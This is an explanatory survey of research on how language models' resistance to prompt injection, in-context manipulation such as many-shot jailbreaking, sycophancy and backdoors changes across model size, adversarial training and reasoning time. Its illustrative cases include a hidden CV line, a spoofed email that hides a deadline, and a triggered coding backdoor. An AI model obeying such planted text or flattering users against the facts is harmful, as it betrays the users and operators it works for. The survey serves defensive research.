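# How the security of language models changes from one generation to the next

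## The four weaknesses and what counts as a generation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots and automated assistants on these models and release new versions several times a year. People also attack these systems. For example, a job applicant may try to trick a screening program into recommending an interview, or a thief may try to get an email assistant to forward a password. Companies now give models access to mailboxes, code and payments, so it matters a lot whether each generation resists such attacks better than the last. There are good reasons to expect either answer.

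The question covers four weaknesses: prompt injection, manipulation through the context window, sycophancy and backdoors. They have different attackers and work in different ways, so one may get better while another gets worse. All four depend on how developers train a model and how it takes in text.

### How developers train a model and what it reads

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the usual next steps: people write good answers for the model to imitate, other people compare answers, and reinforcement learning, a form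 of trial and error, pushes the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. Safety training is the part of these later steps that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, rank instructions by their source and resist attacks. Adversarial training is safety training on attacks generated against the model itself.

In use, a model has only its weights and the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. A simple chatbot's window holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. The window of an agent, a model with access to tools, holds much more. Tools are software functions such as a web search or a "send email" command. The model writes a request for a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the window before the model chooses its next step. When a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's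 mail, the text of every message, whoever sent it, enters the same window as the user's request.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C thinks the comparison is too comforting. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers could prevent the attack with queries that guarantee the engine never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce because it only predicts the next token.

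Developers therefore try to teach models the division through training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, describes the company's version, the instruction hierarchy. Labels mark each piece of input as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and the model is trained to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. The model learns a tendency that sometimes fails, and the failure rate can rise or fall from one model to the next.

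### Who attacks, and what the attacker controls

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an outsider's instructions, placed in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, who is an outsider from the operator's point of view. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot that it is now serving staff and should apply the employee discount. In indirect injection, the attacker never uses the system, but plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model will later retrieve while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's program to approve the candidate.

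The victim of indirect injection is often the user, who may notice nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A spoofed marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The attacker in these tests controls only a fixed portion of one outside source, but sees the conversation in advance, which most real attackers could not do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, assumes an attacker who knows neither the private data in the context window nor the user's earlier conversation, and who must write one text that works across many conversations.

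A jailbreak, which is closely related to prompt injection, is input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST and Shi's team classify jailbreaks as direct attacks or direct injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as different problems, because in a jailbreak the user is the adversary. The distinction is worth keeping. A model that refuses every dangerous question can still forward whichever email a stranger chooses, because forwarding an email is an ordinary task.

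In-context manipulation misleads a model through the evidence in its context window and needs no command. Models pick up patterns from examples in the window without any change to their weights (researchers call this in-context learning), whoever wrote the examples. For example, a seller fills a page with invented praise for a toaster, and a shopping assistant that reads the page recommends the toaster. True examples can mislead a model too. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a report on a public contest for tasks at which larger models do worse, includes a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the worked examples it sees first, good bets always win and bad ones always lose. In the last question, the outcome doesn't match the odds, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their results gets it wrong. The attacker who supplies the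 evidence may be the user or whoever wrote something the model retrieves.

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interest. For example, a student asks for the capital of Australia, gets "Canberra", replies "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the model apologises and agrees. That exchange has no attacker, but sycophancy can be a security problem as well as a safety problem. Shi and colleagues use a battery to illustrate the usual distinction. How often the battery fails in normal use is a question of safety, and how easily an adversary can make it fail from a distance is a question of security. Suppose a company has a model check contractors' work, and a contractor adds a note saying the job clearly meets the specification. The note contains no instruction and no forged document, but if the model leans towards opinions it reads, the contractor has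 steered the verdict. Sycophancy requires the least of an attacker of the four weaknesses, because anyone who can voice an opinion where the model will see it can do the same.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added during training, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a firm might download a free coding model that writes sound code except when a certain project name appears, when it inserts a security hole. The attacker acts long before the victim does and has to control some of the training data or the model itself. NIST lists several ways to gain that control. Publishers sometimes distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and change what they serve. Developers also collect examples and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom might be hostile. An attacker can also offer a finished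 model that contains the backdoor. Adding chosen examples to training data is called data poisoning, and it does not always create a backdoor. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users poisoned it in under 24 hours without a trigger.

### Larger, more capable, newer

"Newer models" can mean larger models, more capable models or newer releases, and mixing these up causes a good deal of confusion. A larger model has more parameters, though McKenzie's team use "larger" more loosely, for any model that took more computation to train, whether through more parameters or more data. A more capable model does better on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. A newer release is the developer's next model, and it usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, training and defences at once.

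Meta's Llama models show that capability can rise without an increase in size. *Meta-SecAlign*, a study of defences against injection, ranks three of them by how well they follow instructions: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion. Llama 3.3 ranks above the larger Llama 3.1, although the two are the same size.

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia, a research family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with consistent architecture and the same roughly 300 billion tokens of pretraining text. Pythia is less realistic, however, because it lags well behind modern models. The paper's second family, Qwen2.5, is much closer to commercial practice, but it went through several further stages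 of training and its developer has not released the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty. The clean experiment would put models of different sizes through the same complete course of later training, but the team could not afford that, so they assumed that Llama models of different sizes had gone through similar courses.

Commercial releases are even further from a clean experiment. To make Gemini 2.5 more secure, Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful injection attacks, paired them with safe responses and trained the model on the result. Gemini 2.5 was also considerably more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the team suspect that the training and the added capability had opposite effects on its resistance to attack. Any difference in resistance between the two models is the net effect of the new defence, the added capability and everything else Google changed.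 More careful testing would measure that difference more precisely, but it would not show how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's recent releases have the same problem. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company has trained each production model since GPT-5.2 against progressively stronger attacking models, so each new version has had another round of defensive training as well as more ability. Comparing releases shows what a customer gets by upgrading, but it cannot show what effect size or capability would have had alone.

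### Two opposed expectations

The optimistic argument is that models should become more secure as their comprehension improves. To resist an injection, a model has to keep track of who wrote which text, work out what the user wanted, and recognize that a request buried in an email is not part of the task. These look like ordinary comprehension skills, which improve with capability. A model with more knowledge of fraud and software should also recognize harmful actions more often.

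Those are two different abilities, and Kurakin and colleagues designed their test to distinguish them. Their attacker tries to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs while the user is booking a tutoring session. Because the call is harmless, knowing what is dangerous doesn't help the model resist. It resists only if it treats text from a tool as information rather than instructions.

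The pessimistic argument starts from the same improvements. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, lists four ways in which progress could help an attacker: a model that uses tools more reliably will also make the tool calls an attacker asks for more reliably, better instruction following extends to planted instructions, a longer context window leaves more room for those instructions, and better reasoning makes a multi-step attack easier to carry out. On this argument, a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out planted ones exactly as written.

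McKenzie and colleagues described a version of this in 2023. In one of their tasks, a model is told to capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. It is shown several examples, then given a sentence that contains a command. A weak model might pass by copying the pattern of the examples. A stronger model can recognise the command, and so might obey it. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases where larger or more capable models do worse.

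The argument from the limit is weaker than it seems. A model that obeyed every instruction, wherever it appeared, would have no defence against commands planted in the text it reads. But a model that perfectly followed its user's instruction to summarise an email would summarise any commands in the email rather than obey them. Security therefore depends on how well a model tells whose instructions count, and on whether that skill grows faster than its general readiness to comply. The theory doesn't settle whether it does, and the answer probably depends on how hard the developer trains for it.

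There are similar disputes about the other weaknesses. A model that learns faster from context should also learn faster from misleading context, yet McKenzie's team suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining, which should make them less likely to accept false claims in the prompt. A more capable model knows the right answer more often, which should help it keep that answer when a user objects, but it may also be better at working out what the user wants to hear. A model that needs fewer examples to learn anything might also need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor.

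Comparisons between generations can also be too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its attacking model, states that "A model that does less is naturally harder to attack". For example, an attacker cannot make a model leak an email if the model is too weak to send one. If early models look secure for that reason, a later rise in successful attacks is partly due to the models' new abilities.

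### Measuring success

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The definition leaves open what counts as one attack, and researchers fill the gap differently. Suppose there are $N$ scenarios with $k$ attempts at each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The rate per attempt is

$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij},$$

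while the rate of success within $k$ attempts counts a scenario as lost if even one attempt gets through:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}.$$

If ten scenarios are attempted ten times each, and five of them have one success each while the rest have none, the first figure is 5% and the second is 50%. The second can rise but not fall as $k$ grows.

Papers use the same name for both kinds of figure. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts. In one of their main experiments, Wallace and colleagues report the share of test cases in which at least one attack worked, as a function of the number of queries the attacker made to the model. Shi and colleagues report a third kind of figure, the share of 500 unseen test conversations in which the single best attack text from their search extracts the private data.

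The criteria for a successful attack vary too. Shi and colleagues require the model to call the right function with the user's actual private data. Dziemian's competition usually also required that the model's final reply give the user no hint of what had happened, which makes success harder to achieve. Howe and colleagues count only the cases that a model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise a small model's ordinary mistakes would be mistaken for successful attacks, making the comparison across sizes worthless.

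The last distinction is between static tests and adaptive attacks. A static test runs the same prewritten attacks against every model. It is easy to run and repeat, but it becomes less informative over time because developers can train on the published attacks or similar ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, human or automated, tries something, looks at how the target responds and revises the attack. Attacks that were tuned against an old model and then replayed unchanged on its successor are a static test of the successor.

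Real attackers adapt, so adaptive tests better reflect the danger that users face. But their results are harder to compare, because each model faces different attacks and the score depends on the attacker's skill, the number of tries allowed and how much of the model's inner workings the attacker can see. If the success rate changes from one generation to the next, the cause may be a change in the model, the attacker or both.

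## Experiments that vary size, adversarial training or reasoning time

Researchers can separate the model's effect on security from the attacker's by holding the attack fixed and changing one thing about the model. They have done this with the number of parameters, the amount of adversarial training and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. Varying size alone gives inconsistent results, but the effect of size is much clearer in models that have trained against attacks.

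### Size without safety training

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot say harmful things, without telling them which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions that ranged from a plain language model to one trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Across 38,961 attacks, the larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack than the smaller ones, while the other versions showed no trend with size.

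That result appears only in the scores of an automated harmlessness rater. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size. The rater is not neutral, because Ganguli and colleagues had trained the reinforcement-learning models to score well with it and paired larger models with larger raters. Three sizes are also too few to establish much of a trend.

Howe and colleagues tested many more sizes and used automated attacks, which they could repeat identically on every model. They tested Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer with one that chooses between two labels. The six classification tasks were spotting spam, telling whether an IMDB film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless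 of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer.

These tasks are simple enough that even a tiny model can do most of them, which makes it possible to compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. The smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy. It misjudged about 14% of film reviews without any attack, and the team excluded such items from the attack success rate. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Before any attack, only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the time.

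The attacks all add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to an otherwise unchanged input. The simplest attack tries random strings. The strongest needs access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The third builds a string piece by piece without access to the weights.

Before any adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than one with 124 million parameters. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Only on the refusal task did resistance improve steadily with size.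 The team suspect this is because the Qwen2.5 chat models used for that task had already been through safety training.

More recent tests on other models also found no steady trend with size. In *JailBound* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were of intermediate size, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested indirect prompt injection and found that attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded most often at 7 billion parameters, with a rate of 47.0%, compared with 42.5% at 14 billion. That gap is only about 22 prompts out of 480, and the larger model ran in a compressed form, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain. The difference between families was larger. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did the ordinary task about as well, but only 27.1% of attacks on it succeeded.

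The attacker's side is much more regular. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the computation spent on an attack, for every model size. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, the relationship was roughly a straight line between the logarithm of the odds and the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

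When $\rho$ is small, this is close to $\rho = 10^b\kappa^a$. If $a$ were 1, doubling the compute would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less, though there were exceptions. For any positive $a$, the curve approaches 100% as compute grows, so a low success rate at one compute budget is a poor guide to the rate at a larger one.

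A comparison at a fixed budget can also miss an effect of size. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much compute to breach with the gradient attack and 2.8 times as much with another attack, while success rates stayed similar across sizes. Part of any such increase arises simply because each query to a larger model takes more compute. The increase would matter to an attacker with little money, but might not to a patient one with plenty of compute.

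### Adding adversarial training

In the second part of their experiment, Howe and colleagues put the classifiers through repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They saved a copy of the model after every round to test how robustness changed with more adversarial training.

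Adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. They also tended to keep their initial advantage over smaller models rather than extend it.

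*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how much defence compute was needed to reduce the gradient attack's success rate to 10% or less. For film reviews, this compute grew with model size to the power of about 0.35, so a model ten times larger needs a little over twice as much, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 3.5 times. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute, so larger models need more compute to defend, but defence is a smaller share of their total.

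Defenders don't know which attack is coming, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in their training. Training against the gradient attack protected models of every size against the weaker attack that works without the weights. Training against random strings helped much less against the gradient attack, and large models gained less from it than small ones. The team guesses that small models had been failing in simpler ways, which simple training could fix.

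The team then moved the hostile string, which had always come at the end of the text during training. When it appeared 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no size reliably withstood it. The team ran this last test only once because of its cost, so the details could change. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who hopes that a large model will extend one defence to every attack, since this attack used the same kind of string in a different place.

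### Comparing what each side spends

If training makes a model harder to attack, and compute makes an attack stronger, the natural next step is to ask which side gets more for its money. Howe and colleagues fixed a target attack success rate of 2%. For each saved copy of a model, they recorded the compute the defender had spent so far, $D$, which includes the cost of finding attacks to train on. They also recorded $A$, the compute an attacker needs on a single input to reach the 2% target. Plotting the logarithm of $A$ against the logarithm of $D$ gives a rising line for each model size, which can be written as

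$$\log A = s\log D + c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A = C\,D^{s},$$

where $s$ is the slope, $c$ the height of the line, and $C$ the same height expressed as a multiplier.

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs too. A slope below 1 favours the attacker. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only $4^{0.5} = 2$ times as much, and a hundredfold increase in defence would force only a tenfold increase in attack. All the slopes the team measured on the spam task were below 1, and the slope was even worse for the defender against an attack the model had not trained on.

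The height of the line also matters, and it rose with model size. In the invented example, a small model might have $A = \sqrt{D}$ and a large one $A = 30\sqrt{D}$. If the defender uses 100 units on each, the attacker needs 10 units against the small model and 300 against the large one. The slope is the same for both, but with the large model the attacker needs more units than the defender instead of fewer.

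The defender loses this advantage by continuing to put more into the same large model. At 900 units, attack and defence use equal amounts, and beyond that the attack again needs less than the defence. With a slope below 1, defence can stay ahead only if the line keeps rising as models grow. The team think it might if the trend across their models continues, but this is a forecast.

The developer does adversarial training once, and it protects every user, whereas $A$ is the compute needed to attack one input. The defender is therefore better off than the slope suggests. But an attacker who finds a string that works on many inputs can spread the compute across them, and may need only one success. The slopes also apply to only one kind of defence. Howe and colleagues point out that there are ways to find attacks for training that use less compute, and that commercial developers probably add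 other protections, such as separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

These experiments are good at showing which change caused an effect. They are much worse at predicting how a commercial release will behave, because a release combines several changes whose effects do not simply add up. Larger size, for example, did little to help models resist an altered attack until adversarial training gave them examples to generalise from. A spam classifier given gibberish is also very different from an agent reading a plausible email. The experiments are still a reason to think that a larger model without better defensive training may be no safer.

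### More time to think

Reasoning time is easier to isolate in a commercial product. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before answering, and many products let the user choose how much reasoning to allow. The weights are the same at every setting, so any change in robustness comes from the extra computation.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked block, which the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks. More reasoning generally lowered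 the attacker's success rate, in many cases to near zero. When the model reasoned very little, a small increase could help the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's more complicated requests.

The team also asked forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. The attackers didn't know which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the team then tried those prompts at the other levels.

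| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as much effort at the highest level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. The three middle levels are hard to tell apart, and reused prompts worked about equally well at the top three.

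Extra reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker that could rephrase harmful questions soon found versions that the model was arguably right to answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot make a vague law precise. They also found weaknesses specific to reasoning models. An attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less. And at a given setting, attacks often succeeded at a higher rate when the model reasoned for unusually long than in typical cases, so some of that extra reasoning was unproductive.

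Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on twelve open models, varying the length of their reasoning by cutting it short or prompting them to continue. One of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to leaking a secret from its own prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data, so they had a clear rule to apply when they reasoned for longer. On directly harmful requests, where the prompt contained no such rule, more reasoning made little difference.

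The same paper also reports the reverse trend. If the reasoning is visible and a response counts as a failure whenever the attacker's material appears anywhere in it, longer reasoning makes things worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, resistance to injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. The argument is simple probability. If every token carries at least a small risk $p$ of producing forbidden text, the chance that some appears within $L$ tokens is at least

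$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at one in ten thousand, an invented figure, that is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a password needs it to appear only once in the visible reasoning. In prompt injection, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker usually cares about what the model finally does, and a planted instruction that shows up only in the reasoning may do no harm. Tools make the problem more serious because a model can act while it is still reasoning. When the team simulated tool calls during reasoning, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no built-in ability to use tools, though, so this result is suggestive at best.

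Later work helps explain why more reasoning time has such uneven effects on how models handle harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the choice to refuse or comply is largely settled when the reasoning begins, and that later steps often change little. Reasoning should help more when the model has to work out what it is being asked. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose emerged only when the model combined scattered pieces of information. The share of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

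In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models against persistent pressure over several turns. Most held up better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The comparison was between different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

A model's earlier training may determine how much it gains from longer reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to explain a failure in OpenAI's results with images. Pictures altered to fool another company's chatbot also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. The researchers argue that reasoning cannot help a model that has misread its input. In their tests, one image-reading model gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially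 trained the part that processes images, after which it gained significantly. If the same holds for text, longer reasoning adds to defensive training but cannot replace it.

The evidence on agents is mixed, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on reasoning made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable to injection in nearly all scenarios, perhaps because it became better at carrying out the planted task without becoming better at spotting it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, a much stronger target, became slightly less vulnerable with more reasoning. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium effort, then ran the same attacker against it at three effort settings on 560 test cases. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 48.4% of cases at low effort,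 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. On one of the three groups of tasks, high effort was worse than medium.

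## Experiments on manipulation through the context window

Much of the usefulness of language models comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input alone. A company can show a model how it wants invoices labelled instead of paying to retrain it, and a search assistant can answer from a news story that appeared after its training ended. But whoever writes the examples or the story can use the same ability to change what the model does. Stronger models tend to learn faster from their input, so their security depends partly on whether they also get better at judging which input to learn from.

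### The many-shot power law

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By the following spring, some held a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied what this growth meant for safety training. They filled prompts with examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, then added a final request. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model of the time, almost never gave harmful answers to requests about deception when the prompt contained four examples or fewer. It gave them 6% of the time with 16 examples, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models in the study, from four developers, adopt the unwanted behaviour on a set of questions about personality.

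A success rate is a coarse measure when nearly every attempt fails, so the researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to one particular harmful answer. Call this $P_n$ when the prompt contains $n$ examples. Its average negative logarithm followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P_n] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly more examples bring it down, and $K$ is its lower limit. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$.

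A hypothetical model with $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ shows why the difference between intercept and exponent matters. With 16 examples, the left side is $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$, so the typical probability of the harmful answer is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Safety training could then either double $C$ or halve $\alpha$.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | $C$ doubled to 16 | $\alpha$ halved to 0.25 |
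|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling $C$ makes the model look far safer in a test with one example, but the attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ has no effect with one example, but it raises the number needed to reach a probability of 37% from 64 to 4,096. Raising the floor $K$ would be better still, because with $K = 3$ the probability could never exceed about 5%, however long the prompt.

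Anil and colleagues found that safety training, whether by imitation of good answers or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and left the exponent about where it was. They got the same result when they trained models on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. The floor did not move much either. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of the work, says such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Adding a warning to the prompt before the model read it worked better, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how much this defence would reduce the models' usefulness.

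The same kind of curve appeared on six sets of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, where the examples were harmless and the model was meant to learn from them. This suggests that the attack uses the model's normal learning ability, which a developer would not want to remove. Anil and colleagues also show how a power law could arise in a simplified model where one component averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the expected result approaches its limit at a rate proportional to $1/n$. They did not test whether real models work this way.

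*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) offers a different account, in which each example updates the model's estimate of what task it is doing. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the conversation calls for compliance, and each example doubles those odds. Ten examples bring them to about even. If safety training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs only ten more examples. In experiments on GPT-2 models of several sizes and on newer models trained to follow instructions, the paper's law accurately predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that later training had suppressed.

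Anil and colleagues also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents and so needed fewer examples. This was not true of every task. In an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent at every size fitted the results well on two sets of ordinary questions, but not on the personality questions. Findings about how size affects harmless learning may therefore not carry over to unwanted learning.

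### Later tests with more training and longer prompts

The claim that training cannot change the exponent is not true in general. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then trained the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. The training substantially flattened the slope on all four test sets and often removed it. With 48 examples in the prompt, the most they could reliably fit, almost no attacks succeeded. The model could still learn from harmless examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

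One likely reason for the different result is the length of the attacks in the training data. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten examples, while most of Ackerman and Panickssery's contained between 8 and about 50. The models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. On one test set a slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the trained model would start to fail there at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They found this reassuring because they put the model's context window at about 8,000 tokens. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models at 128,000 tokens, so a user could reach the projected failure point.

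In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests. They repeated each experiment five times with the examples in the prompt in a different order. As prompts grew longer, the attacks' success rate peaked early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The total length of the context mattered more than the number of examples in it, and the topic and harmfulness of the examples made little difference.

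Developers carry out safety training mostly on shorter conversations, and this result looks more like that training becoming unreliable in very long prompts than like the model learning from bad examples. However, the full pattern appeared only when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length. Kim and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas the power law describes the probability of a particular answer. Both studies indicate that tests with short prompts are a poor guide to results with long ones, but a developer could not safely use the smooth curve from one study to predict the results of the other.

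### More capable models can recognise the attack as well

Larger models can be easier to manipulate and also more likely to refuse. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) tested a different in-context jailbreak on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and harmless answers that missed the hidden meaning. The manipulation mostly failed on the smallest models because they did not understand it. Larger models needed fewer examples to be misled, but they also refused more often when the prompt contained many examples.

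In such a case, the number of examples in the test partly decides which model looks safest. The largest model's refusals make it look safer when there are many examples, but it rarely refuses when there are few. Yona and colleagues conclude that larger models tended to be more vulnerable overall. The refusals still matter for the longer trend, because they show that better comprehension can help a model recognise an attack as well as follow it.

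Successive commercial releases do not become steadily more or less secure. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found one in-context weakness in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but not in GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, so upgrading from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have introduced it.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Evidence that larger models might be easier to mislead dates back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues. It drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11 tasks. The organisers tested models from several developers, and the largest model had used about 100,000 times as much training computation as the smallest.

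On the prompt injection task, which involved capitalising sentences that contain commands, results improved with scale up to around $10^{21}$ training operations. Beyond that, every family got worse, apparently because the models had begun to follow the planted command. The worst large models came from families that had received extra training to be helpful or follow instructions. However, the score measured only the probability of the correct continuation, so some of the decline may reflect larger models becoming more confident in a mistake they were already making.

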